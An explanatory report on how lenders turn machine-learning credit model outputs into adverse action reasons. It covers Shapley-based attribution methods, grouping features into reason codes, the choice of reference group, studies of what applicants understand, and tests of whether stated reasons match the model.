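Sundararajan and Najmi proposed **Baseline Shapley**, in which features that haven't switched yet keep the values of one fixed reference record. The Wells Fargo team adapted it for adverse action notices. In the card example, there are 1,024 ways to mix the refused applicant's ten values with the reference applicant's. The method runs the network on each mixture and puts the results into the formula. Nair and colleagues consider this practical for up to about 20 features. With 20, it would take around a million runs per refused applicant.

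The observational approach instead averages the model's output over people who share the features already switched. This can attribute part of the score to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model receives both income and credit use but its formula uses only credit use, and the two move together perfectly in the lender's data. Income then reveals credit use, so the observational method gives each feature half the effect. A lender using this method could cite income in its letter, although the CFPB's comments allow lenders to name only factors they actually considered or scored. Baseline Shapley gives income zero because switching it never changes the score.

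*Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on attribution in financial models, also favors Baseline Shapley because it preserves the desirable properties better than other versions. It works especially well with monotonic constraints. If more inquiries can never lower the estimated risk, their contribution can't be negative for an applicant with three when the reference applicant has none. Inquiries also can't count against an applicant who has fewer than the reference applicant.

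The Wells Fargo network had such constraints on only six of its ten features, and the results for the other four can look odd. Another refused applicant was much riskier, with a default probability of 0.858. This person owed far more in total than the reference applicant, yet total debt contributed −0.201, slightly in the refused applicant's favor.

The lender must also decide which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that the most important feature can change depending on whether the output is a probability, log-odds or the decision itself. In the invented model, missed payments contribute 1.75 to the log-odds and the other feature contributes 1.25. But if the lender explains the decision to refuse, each feature gets one half, since neither would have led to a refusal alone.

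### Faster methods for larger models

A model with 100 features would need more than a million trillion trillion runs per applicant, so lenders with large models use methods that exploit the model's structure. This is fairly easy with boosted trees because each route through a tree depends on only a few features. TreeSHAP, the standard method, calculates the features' shares within each tree and adds them up across the trees. It comes with SHAP, a popular free software library for calculating Shapley values.

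TreeSHAP has two variants, which handle missing features differently. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the path-dependent variant follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way, as *GPUTreeShap* (2020) explains. The weights come from the trees themselves, so two models that give every applicant the same score could yield different reasons if their trees were built differently. With this variant, the lender also cannot choose the comparison group.

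The **interventional** variant fills in missing features from a set of background records that the lender supplies. The result equals the average of Baseline Shapley run against each record. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), this result depends only on the model's outputs for given inputs. The paper also says that the software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 background records and that the method slows down as more are used. FinRegLab reports that lenders frequently use this variant with XGBoost because research suggests it is more accurate than the faster alternative.

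Trees have another drawback, which no method of dividing the score can remove. Their output changes in steps, so two applicants with almost identical records can fall on opposite sides of a step and get different scores. Nair and colleagues argue that a lender can't sensibly explain such a difference to the applicants, but they accept that the steps may be small when a model combines many trees.

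For neural networks, lenders tend to use **Integrated Gradients**. Instead of switching features one by one, it moves all of them together in a straight line from the reference applicant $r$ to the refused applicant $x$. Along the way it tracks how sensitive the output $f$ is to each feature:

$$\text{contribution of } k = (x_k - r_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\bigl(r + t(x-r)\bigr)\,dt$$

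In practice, the software takes many small steps along the line and adds up the results. It can calculate the sensitivity to every feature at once, so the work doesn't double with each extra feature. The contributions again add up to the whole difference, but they can differ from those of Baseline Shapley. If the output is $u^2v$ and both features go from 0 to 1, Baseline Shapley gives each feature one half, because the output stays at 0 until both have switched. Integrated Gradients gives $u$ two thirds and $v$ one third. For the product $uv$, both methods give each feature one half.

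The method needs a smooth model. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the standard method would give every input a contribution of zero. FinRegLab also warns that the straight line may pass through records unlike any real applicant's.

### Why lenders stopped explaining a simpler model

When lenders first adopted machine learning, some tried to avoid these calculations by training a second, linear model to imitate the first model's scores and taking the reasons from the linear one. FinRegLab states that lenders should not use such proxy models for notices, because these models can't accurately measure how important each feature is in the original.

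A proxy can give the wrong main reason for a refusal. Suppose the invented model has a third feature, recent inquiries, that always adds 1.5 to the log-odds. A linear proxy has to give missed payments the same effect for everyone. If it learns from equal numbers of applicants with every combination of features, that effect will be 1.75, the average of 1.0 and 2.5. An applicant with missed payments, many inquiries and low credit use has log-odds of −1.0, and the lender refuses them. In the lender's model, inquiries added 1.5 and missed payments added only 1.0, but a letter based on the proxy would list missed payments first because the proxy gives them 1.75.

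Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, or **LIME**, is a more careful version of the same idea. It generates artificial records similar to the applicant's, runs the real model on them, and fits a simple model that gives the closest records the most weight. The simple model only has to be accurate for records close to the applicant's. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for notices because the reference applicant may be too different from the actual applicant for the simple model to be accurate. LIME's results also depend heavily on how the developer defines closeness and how many records are generated. FinRegLab says that lenders now use LIME less, sometimes only as a baseline for judging other tools.

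Shapley methods at least run the lender's own model. A later section reports how accurate they turn out to be in tests.

### Correlated features

Credit records contain many versions of the same information, which causes two problems for these calculations. One is that switching a single feature can create an applicant who could not exist. A person in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation owed $16,229 on a credit limit of $30,809, which is 53% of the limit. If the software changed only the percentage, to 27%, the three numbers would be inconsistent, and the model's score for that record would mean little. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch the balance, limit and percentage together.

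Blocks can still produce unusual mixtures, such as one person's delinquencies with another's debts. This did little harm in the simulation, where the true risk was known and the model was about as accurate on the mixtures as on the refused applicants themselves. Real lenders can't make that check, because the mixtures aren't real borrowers with repayment outcomes.

The other problem is that a single reason gets split across related features. The riskier of the two Wells Fargo applicants had three features recording late payments, which contributed 1.850, 1.712 and 0.984 to the gap. The age of the oldest account contributed 1.565. A letter giving the top two reasons based on these numbers would cite late payments twice and leave out the short credit history. When the team switched the three late-payment features together, they contributed 4.476 and the age of the oldest account contributed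 1.785, so the letter would cite both late payments and the short credit history.

Many lenders calculate a value for each feature and then add up the values within each group. FinRegLab says this is valid because Shapley values can be added. But Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum doesn't generally equal the group's value when its features are switched together. For the Wells Fargo applicant, the three separate values add up to 4.546, slightly more than the group's value of 4.476.

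The difference comes from effects that involve three or more features. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log-odds only if an applicant has a late credit card payment, a late car payment and high credit use. Whichever feature switches last gets the whole 3, so each gets 1 on average, and the two late-payment features total 2. If the two late-payment features switch as a unit, that unit and credit use each get 1.5 on average. The lender's choice of method therefore determines whether late payments rank above credit use or tie with it.

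**Owen values**, which some lenders have begun using, avoid this inconsistency. They use the same averaging but allow only orders in which the features in a group switch one after another. In the example, each late-payment feature gets 0.75 and credit use gets 1.5. The values within a group always add up to the value of the group as a unit, so a lender can report the group and still see how much each feature contributed. But someone has to decide which features belong together, and a different grouping can change the reasons.

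### Choosing the reference group

Nair and colleagues say that their method works with any reference applicant the model would approve. Their options include a reference with near-perfect values on every feature and one with typical values. The reference could also be the point closest to the refused applicant at which the model would approve the loan, which would show the smallest changes needed. The lender would then have to explain to its customers why each had a different benchmark, and the position of the line between approval and refusal is only an estimate. Another variant looks for the nearest approval using only features that the applicant can change.

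In their example, they used the 75th percentile of each feature, after reversing the age of the oldest account so that higher values meant more risk. This composite may not match any real customer, and it was far safer than approval required. The refused applicant had narrowly missed the cut-off, so about 93% of the gap the reasons explained was the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and a very safe one. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line, since the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application and where it fell short.

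Lenders don't all follow this advice. FinRegLab reports that many SHAP tools by default compare applicants with a random sample of the data used to develop the model. Many lenders replace that sample with approved applicants, but some use everyone who applied.

Limiting the reference group to people near the approval line still leaves many ways to choose it. In their October 2026 paper, Sudjianto and Burakov refused the riskiest 20% of simulated applicants and compared them with people who had narrowly passed. For one comparison, they drew 50 of these people at random. For the other, they chose the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted the two records into the same final group.

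The applicant with the $30,809 limit, who had a credit history of more than 24 years, is the one mentioned earlier whose main reason changed with the comparison group. The contributions to the gap in log-odds show why:

| | Compared with random narrow passers | Compared with similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
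| Age of accounts | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

A comparison gives little weight to whatever the applicant and the comparison group share. The random group used 53% of their credit on average, the same as the applicant, so credit use couldn't explain much of the gap. Just over half of them had any delinquency. Everyone in the similar group had one, which made the applicant's own less distinctive, but they used only about half as much of their credit as the applicant did.

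In the first column, age of accounts is the only other item that counts against the applicant, so a letter with two reasons would cite it, despite the applicant's 24-year history. The model had learned this correctly, because Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that a long history increased the risk for people using much of their credit, to see whether their methods would detect it. A real lender that found such a result would need to check whether the pattern was real before putting it in a letter.

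They picked this applicant because the change was so large, but switching comparison groups changed the main reason for 32% of all the refused applicants they examined. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed the main reason for only about 7%. In this simulation, then, the choice of comparison group affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did. The figures might differ for real applicants, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the simulation. Both comparison groups consisted of people who had narrowly passed, so the CFPB's comments give a lender no clear way to choose between them.

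### What a feature reveals about default

One way to avoid choosing a comparison group is to ask a different question. Sudjianto and Burakov's **conditional weight of evidence** measures how much a feature changes the estimated risk once the rest of the record is known:

$$W_j = \text{log-odds of default given the whole record} - \text{log-odds given everything except } j$$

A positive value means higher risk, the reverse of the scorecard convention. Suppose 10% of people with otherwise identical records default, and learning about an applicant's revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, so the value for revolving credit is ln 2.25, or 0.81.

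The conditional weight accounts for context that a scorecard's weight of evidence misses. In the simulation, the ordinary weight for using less than 20% of one's credit was −1.71, a strong sign of low risk. For people with established credit histories, the conditional weight averaged only −0.49, because a clean payment record and few inquiries already provided much of the same information.

For the applicant in the table, the values were 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, calculated without a comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov state that these values are not adverse action reasons. The figures describe what the applicant's record indicates about default, whereas the notice has to explain the model's score. A model can give too little weight to an informative feature or too much to a weak one, and the notice would have to reflect that.

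The figures also don't add up to the total evidence. If two features are copies of each other, each adds nothing once the other is known, even if together they are informative. For the refused applicants, the separate values added up to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, while the value of the whole record was between 1.39 and 1.58. Averaging over the orders in which features can be added, as in the Shapley formula, recovers the missing amount by dividing the shared information among the features, but then the result no longer shows what each feature adds to the rest.

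### When two factors act together

Once the lender has chosen a reference applicant and a grouping, the Shapley formula gives exact shares, but these can still be a poor guide to what matters for the applicant. In the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. In half of all orders, credit history switches before credit use and adds nothing, and then credit use adds the full 4. In the other half, the reverse happens, so each gets an average of 2.

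| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would therefore leave out the factors most worth correcting. Four reasons would cover every factor here, but real models usually have many more factors than fit in a letter.

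Ranking by the last column would not fix the problem. The letter would then list credit history and credit use, but correcting both would lower the log-odds by only 4, no more than correcting either one alone. Correcting the delinquency and the inquiries would lower them by 5.5. The best pair to correct is the delinquency and either credit history or credit use, which would lower the log-odds by 7, but neither ranking produces that pair.

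Ranking by single corrections fails in their counter-example, where either factor alone triggers the penalty and an applicant has both. Correcting just one factor leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. The Shapley calculation credits both. If the penalty is again 4 and the reference applicant has neither problem, the first factor to switch adds 4 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each factor again gets 2.

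The values are the same in both cases, even though fixing one factor removes the whole penalty in the first and none of it in the second. To find out which case applies, a lender has to test the changes on the model.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that ranking by Shapley value makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap in scores. Neither Regulation B nor the CFPB's comments define the phrase that way. Wells Fargo has nevertheless applied for a patent on the procedure.

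## How model factors become the sentences an applicant reads

A Shapley calculation produces a number for each feature's contribution, and the lender turns these numbers into a few short sentences for the applicant. To do this, the lender assigns each feature to a reason code, a standard phrase such as "credit utilization too high". FinRegLab explains that, with very rare exceptions, each feature has only one code, but many features can share the same one. For each refused applicant, the lender's software adds up the contributions under each code, ranks the totals and puts the phrases for the top four or five in the letter.

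### Grouping features into reasons

FinRegLab gives the example of a refused applicant whose largest contributions are these:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Store card delinquencies, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
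| Store card delinquencies, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Credit utilization today | 101% | 0.10 | Utilization too high |
| Average utilization, last 6 months | 99% | 0.10 | Utilization too high |
| Total unsecured credit owed | $124,058 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 1 | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |

If the lender ranked the features one by one, delinquency features would take all four places in a four-reason letter. Some of them overlap, since a payment missed two weeks ago counts in both the 30-day and the 90-day totals. Once the lender groups them, they total 0.7 and take one place, leaving room for utilization at 0.2, unsecured balances at 0.1 and the bankruptcy at 0.1.

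The lender can add these numbers because they are all shares of the same gap between the applicant's score and the reference group's. The totals account for the whole gap no matter how the lender groups the features. But as the previous section explained, the total for a group of features usually differs from the share the group would get if its features were switched together.

For the riskier Wells Fargo applicant, the contributions of the two debt features add up to −0.173, but Nair and colleagues got −0.328 when they switched both features at once. The difference wouldn't have changed the letter, because the groups rank in the same order with either figure.

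### Who decides the groups

The law doesn't specify how to group the factors, and the lender's choice of groups can change which reasons the applicant is given. If the lender in FinRegLab's example had separate codes for bank cards and store cards, each would total 0.35. Those two reasons and utilization would take the first three places, and the unsecured balances and the bankruptcy would tie for fourth.

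According to FinRegLab, lenders usually start grouping features by looking at how developers built them. If a model uses the average, highest and lowest card balance, for instance, all three might go under "high credit card balances". Some lenders then look for strongly correlated features, but only to prompt discussion, since correlation alone doesn't justify a group. Many also set principles about how much detail helps consumers, and some work backward from those principles. Lenders then generate sample letters and may have compliance or legal staff review the results.

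Upstart, an online lender, adds up Shapley values within predefined groups of similar features, according to its undated *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. It was also developing software to group features by the meaning of their descriptions. A language model would draft the sentence for each group, and a person would revise it. Upstart planned to introduce this by the end of 2024. Features with similar descriptions can affect the score differently, so the reviewer would need to compare each group with the model's behavior and check that the sentence reads well.

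A broad group of features can hide what counted against the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that when revolving credit as a whole lowers someone's score, the total doesn't show whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. Contributions within a group can also cancel out. If one feature adds 0.5 to the log-odds and another subtracts 0.4, the group totals only 0.1 and may be left out of the letter, even if the first feature counted against the applicant more than any other.

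Another risk is combining information from different sources. A high debt-to-income ratio could come from an error in the credit bureau's record of debts or in the bank statements used for income, and the applicant would need to know which to check. FinRegLab says some lenders avoid such ratios for this reason.

More detail can also mislead. Someone who has never missed a mortgage payment would quickly spot a mistake on reading "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans". But other applicants might respond by paying their mortgage before their other debts, even though serious delinquencies on those debts would probably hurt their score about as much. Some lenders therefore prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

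### Too high or too low

Lenders don't have to tell applicants whether a factor was too high or too low, but if they do, they must get it right. This is harder when very high and very low values are both risky, which FinRegLab reports is often true of credit use.

Suppose a model adds 0.6 to an applicant's log-odds if they use less than 5% of their available credit, nothing between 5% and 30%, and 1.0 above 30%. For an applicant using 2%, credit use could be a principal reason for refusal, but "utilization too high" would be false. If the applicant responded by using even less credit, the penalty would remain.

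Lenders have several ways to deal with this:

- **Constrain the model.** A monotonic constraint makes the score move in one direction only, so one phrase fits everyone. This works well if the bend in the curve is just noise. If light users really are riskier, the constraint can make the model less accurate.
- **Split the feature.** Developers can use a second feature to capture the opposite trend, or write separate codes for too few and too many credit lines. The lender then has to make sure that each applicant gets the right one.
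- **Choose the wording for each applicant.** Upstart calculates a "directionality score" that measures how well a statement such as "balances too high" fits the applicant's own values. If it fits poorly, the software can choose a different statement.
- **Leave the direction out.** The applicant then has to guess it.

The right direction can also depend on the rest of the applicant's record. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, using more credit always raises the risk for someone with a ten-year history. But for someone whose oldest account is two years old and who has no serious delinquency, the risk falls as utilization rises from zero to about 32%, then climbs. Two applicants who both use 20% of their credit could therefore need opposite wording.

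Lenders often check the direction of a feature's effect with a partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output at each value of the feature. The average can rise steadily even if the output falls for a minority of applicants. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate curve for each applicant, so it can reveal such cases.

Missing information causes a similar problem. If an applicant chose not to report any savings, a letter citing "current savings and investments" would suggest that the savings were too small. Upstart instead cites a "lack of information" about them.

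### Why a list of factors is not advice

Even when all the reasons are accurate, the applicant may not know how to act on them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that features are not actions. To increase their income, for example, applicants might change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these may affect other features too.

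Their example is a model that uses income and time in the current job. With made-up numbers, suppose a lender adds income in thousands of dollars to twice the years in the job and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in the same job for three years scores 56. The letter cites income, and $4,000 more would be enough if nothing else changed. But if the applicant takes a new job at $55,000, the years go back to zero and the score falls to 55. Staying another year and getting a $2,000 raise would bring the score to 60.

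The same thing can happen with credit cards. Suppose someone owes $1,000 on one card and $4,000 on another, each with a $5,000 limit, so they are using 50% of their credit. Paying off the first card lowers this to 40%, but also closing it raises it to 80%, because they then owe $4,000 on a single $5,000 limit.

The features left out of the letter matter too. An applicant told to raise their income and reduce their debt may not know that the model also counts time in the job, and could hurt their next application by changing employers.

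One alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have led to approval, such as earning $5,000 more. This is more precise, but Barocas and colleagues show that it has many of the same problems. To find the smallest change that would work, the lender has to compare changes in different factors, such as income and time in a job. One lender might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the job and another might use $10,000, so they could recommend different changes to the same person. The lender may also retrain its model before the applicant has made the change. Some scholars propose requiring lenders to honor the original offer in that case.

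People also differ on what counts as a small change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which people compared two sets of changes for each of 20 rejected loan applications. Their ideas of which changes were difficult differed so much that no fixed set of weights captured them. A lender could tailor its advice by learning more about each applicant's health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade the applicant's privacy.

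They also see a case for citing factors that applicants can't change. If a refusal depended mostly on such a factor, advice about something easier to change would hide the main reason and might leave the applicant thinking they could have controlled the outcome. This would be especially harmful if the factor pointed to discrimination. FinRegLab likewise says that a lender can't leave out a past bankruptcy just because the applicant can do nothing about it.

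So the argument is strongest against the idea that notices teach people how to get approved. It is much weaker against the idea that notices help people correct errors, since someone who has never been bankrupt only needs to see the word "bankruptcy" to know something is wrong. A later section describes a test of whether refused applicants had a path to approval within a year.

### What people understand

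*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports the largest experiment here. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five hypothetical credit applicants. Participants saw each applicant's details, an algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

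The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but didn't say how the algorithm used it. The second listed only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. The third added averages and data sources to the second, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows roughly what percentage of each group judged the four refusals correctly:

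| Refusal | All data | Features used | Features, averages and sources | Same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Based on wrong data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Relied too much on one feature | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Ignored relevant features | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |

The second kind is the closest to a US notice, although a notice doesn't have to give importance or direction. This kind made people slightly better at spotting wrong data but clearly worse at challenging a flawed rule. The group that saw all the data accepted the correct refusal about as often as the others did, so it wasn't just challenging everything. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who were shown the algorithm's logic checked whether it had been followed and gave less thought to whether it made sense.

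The result for wrong data is the clearest, because participants could compare the algorithm's data with the applicant's true details on the screen. Real applicants could do this only if they knew their own records or ordered a credit report. The other two errors are more debatable. In one, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts, and the researchers counted this as wrong because their simplified model of missed payments had mispredicted the outcome. But a participant could reasonably think that debt collections were a good reason to refuse credit.

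The explanations did teach people some facts about the algorithm. About 85% of those who saw the features used could name the most important one, compared with 67% of those who saw all the data. They also felt more confident about challenging wrong decisions (78% against 72%), even though they did worse overall. That mismatch is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how well they understand lenders. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* reports one such survey from October 2025, in which nearly two-thirds of 2,199 cardholders said they had little or no understanding of how card issuers decide requests for higher limits.

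In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on features. But they were acting as lenders, and an applicant might care more about what would have changed the result.

Showing people the Shapley values directly doesn't seem to help much either. Experts who reviewed plots of them for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, found the format confusing. One expert still thought customers could contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to inquire further.

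None of these studies used real US notices. Lenders could test their own wording on customers before sending it out, but FinRegLab reports that few seem to do so.

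## Tests of whether the stated reasons match the model

A letter can be clearly worded and still name the wrong features. Unlike a points scorecard, a boosted-tree model or neural network has no table to check the reasons against, so researchers have had to find indirect ways to measure **faithfulness**, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. (Some of them call it fidelity.)

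### The FinRegLab and Stanford experiment

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Stanford economists Blattner and Spiess (2023) ran a large test of the tools lenders use to find the reasons for a model's decisions. They worked with FinRegLab and seven companies that sell software for building or explaining models. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such products for consumer lending.

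The study used data from one of the three national credit bureaus, covering 2009 to 2017. The sample consisted of more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether an applicant would go bankrupt or seriously default on any card within two years.

The team built two models it calls simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network, which each used 44 features. It also built two it calls complex, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, which each used 652. The complex models were more accurate. XGBoost had an 87% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

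The researchers treated a predicted default probability above 10% as a refusal and randomly chose 3,000 applicants whom XGBoost would refuse. Each tool had to name the four features that drove each decision. Five of the companies took part in this task, and the researchers added four open-source tools.

Four of the nine tools picked the features with the largest positive Shapley values, the ones that raised the predicted risk most. Two others ranked Shapley values by size and ignored the sign, so they could list a strength as a reason for refusal. If a long record of repaid loans lowers someone's log-odds by 2 and missed payments raise them by 1.5, these tools put the repaid loans first. The remaining three used LIME.

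### Matching applicants and changing features

The researchers had no list of correct answers, so they compared each tool's choices with features picked at random.

The nearest-neighbor test compared each applicant with another who had almost the same values on the four features the tool named. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to two missed payments, 95% credit use, five recent inquiries and a one-year history. If the model approves someone else with those four values, something else in the first applicant's record must have mattered. The better the tool, the fewer of these neighbors the model should approve.

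In the **perturbation test**, the researchers improved the four named features and ran the model again. They moved each numerical feature by one standard deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ, in the direction expected to help according to the tool, while staying within the range of values in the data. If the tool has found the right features, the probability of default should fall more than it does when random features change.

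The table gives average results, with changes in the probability of default in percentage points.

| How the four features were chosen | Neighbors approved, complex models | Neighbors approved, logistic regression | Change in default probability, complex models | Change in default probability, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 9% | −4 | −7 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 | −12 |
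| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 |

On the complex models, the tools that used positive Shapley values did far better than chance. They also passed a harder version of the perturbation test, which changed the feature most closely correlated with each named one. LIME did only slightly better than chance. The features it named beat random ones in 56% of the perturbation comparisons, and the changes meant as improvements made applicants look riskier on average. The two tools that ignored the sign fell in between on the neighbor test, with 15% to 24% of neighbors approved.

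The gap was smaller for the logistic regression, and LIME did best on the perturbation test. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME's linear approximations suit that kind of model. But one of the tools that ignored the sign still did badly. Changing the features it picked in the supposedly helpful direction raised the average probability of default by 8 percentage points.

Greater complexity didn't always make the reasons less accurate. On the neighbor test, the best type of tool did slightly better with the complex models than with the logistic regression. But choosing a poor tool reduced accuracy more when the model was complex. The published results don't identify the companies, so a lender can't use them to choose a vendor.

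The two tests have different weaknesses. A feature can pass the neighbor test without affecting the score, because applicants who match on four features tend to match on many others. For example, if income and credit use are correlated and the model uses credit use but not income, people with the same income will still tend to get the same decision. The perturbation test detects this, because changing income alone doesn't change the score.

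But the perturbation test also depends on the direction the tool gives. A tool that gives the right feature but the wrong direction will fail the test, even though a US letter doesn't have to state the direction. This may explain some of LIME's poor results on the complex models, but not the neighbor results, which don't depend on direction.

Beating random features is also a fairly weak test. On the complex models, even the best tool's changes were enough to get only 15% of the refused applicants approved. The average fall in default probability was about 17% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions for the 3,000 applicants. Some applicants were far from the cut-off, and a model with hundreds of features gives each one little weight. A letter based on such a model may name the right four features and still explain only a small part of the applicant's score.

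The researchers also ran the perturbation test on five models the companies had built. For three of them, the first two named features had a larger effect than the last two only about half the time, so the order of the reasons meant very little.

### Agreement between tools

Blattner and Spiess then counted how many of the four features two tools had in common when they explained the same decision. They repeated the count after grouping the features, first into 14 kinds of information, such as credit utilization or age of account, and then into just four loan product categories. These are the average overlaps, out of four, among the tools that used positive Shapley values:

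| | Same feature | Same kind of information | Same product category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Complex models | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

According to the study's introduction, most disagreements among the better tools on complex models disappear once related features count as the same. By these counts, that is true only when features are grouped by product category, and "credit cards" would be a very vague reason for a refusal. Grouping by kind of information removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. Broad groups also produce more agreement by chance. On the complex models, the LIME tools shared 0.3 features but 1.5 kinds of information.

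The correlations support the claim better. Features that two of the better tools put in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45 for the complex models, against 0.17 for random pairs. So the tools often disagreed about which of several related features to name.

It is surprising that the tools disagreed so much about the logistic regression, because that kind of model has no shared effects to divide, so tools with the same settings should give identical answers. The disagreement probably came from the settings, such as the reference group or whether the tool explained a probability or log-odds. One company's tool also included only continuous features whose effect always ran in the same direction.

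### The search for a path to approval

For their last test, the researchers asked the companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within 12 months, ideally no more than four changes per applicant. They told the companies which features could change in a year, in which direction, and by how much they usually changed. Some companies tried out changes to the most important features by hand, while others used search algorithms. The table shows the average results.

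| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool found changes that would get 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person. Another used only four changes but worked for just 7% of applicants. Even with the logistic regression, the tool that got everyone approved with four changes relied partly on unrealistic ones, as 52% of its changes fell outside the range seen in the data.

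The figures could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Paying off a card can improve several features at once, and a tool that changes one feature at a time misses the extra benefit. It also misses the harm when someone pays off a card with a personal loan, which improves one feature but worsens another. The researchers chose the 3,000 applicants using XGBoost, so the other models might have approved some of them without any changes.

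The proposed changes overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. For the complex models, the typical applicant's path to approval included only one of the four features the same company's tool named as reasons. For more than a third of applicants, the two lists had no features in common. So a tool can explain a refusal well and still be a poor source of advice, as the earlier argument that features are not actions would suggest.

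### Testing the reason codes

The experiment didn't cover the last step, in which a lender turns features into reason codes. The credit bureau required the team to hide the names of some features from the companies, and few of the companies offered to produce reason codes. The models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's own models. And because nobody knew the correct reasons, Blattner and Spiess could show that the features a tool identified mattered more than some others, but not that they mattered most.

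FinRegLab's 2026 framework for banks still cites the study as evidence that some tools work and others don't. The framework also adapts the perturbation test to cover reason codes. For each reason in a refused applicant's letter, the lender replaces the applicant's values for every feature under that code with those of one of its best applicants, chosen at random, and runs the model again. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. The lender can repeat this with several good applicants and average the results.

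In FinRegLab's earlier example, the applicant's main reason was recent card delinquencies. Replacing all four delinquency features with those of someone who has never been late removes that reason from the list and moves utilization to the top, with 0.23. The lender also tests reasons that ranked too low to appear in the letter. Replacing the features behind those reasons should improve the score by less.

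Changing the features together is more realistic than changing them one at a time, because a person's 30-day and 90-day delinquency counts have to be consistent. But it can still produce unrealistic combinations. Utilization and total unsecured debt have separate codes in the example, so the test could combine a good applicant's low utilization with the refused applicant's $124,058 of debt.

The change in score is better evidence than the change in a reason's rank, because the score comes straight from the model. A feature with the same value as the reference applicant's always gets a Shapley value of zero. So if the lender copies values from people much like its reference group, the reason will nearly always move down the list, even if the original ranking was poor.

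But two examples from Shanklin and colleagues show that a correct Shapley calculation can fail that part of the test. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the score unchanged. If the penalty applies only when both are present, fixing a low-ranked problem can improve the score more than fixing one listed in the letter. A failure can therefore mean that the lender made a mistake, or only that the test and the tool measure importance differently. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test "does not provide perfect ground truth".

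### Tests with known answers

When the true importance of each feature is unknown, researchers can create artificial data in which they set it themselves. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, a working paper from Spain's central bank, created 250 artificial datasets that resembled loan records. For each feature, they controlled how much the values for defaulters overlapped with those for everyone else, and how many values were noisy, extreme or missing. They added up these four measures to get the true ranking, in which the feature with the lowest total was the most important.

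They then trained an XGBoost model and a neural network on each dataset and ranked the features by the average size of their Shapley values, using the SHAP software. For comparison, they used permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much less accurate the model becomes.

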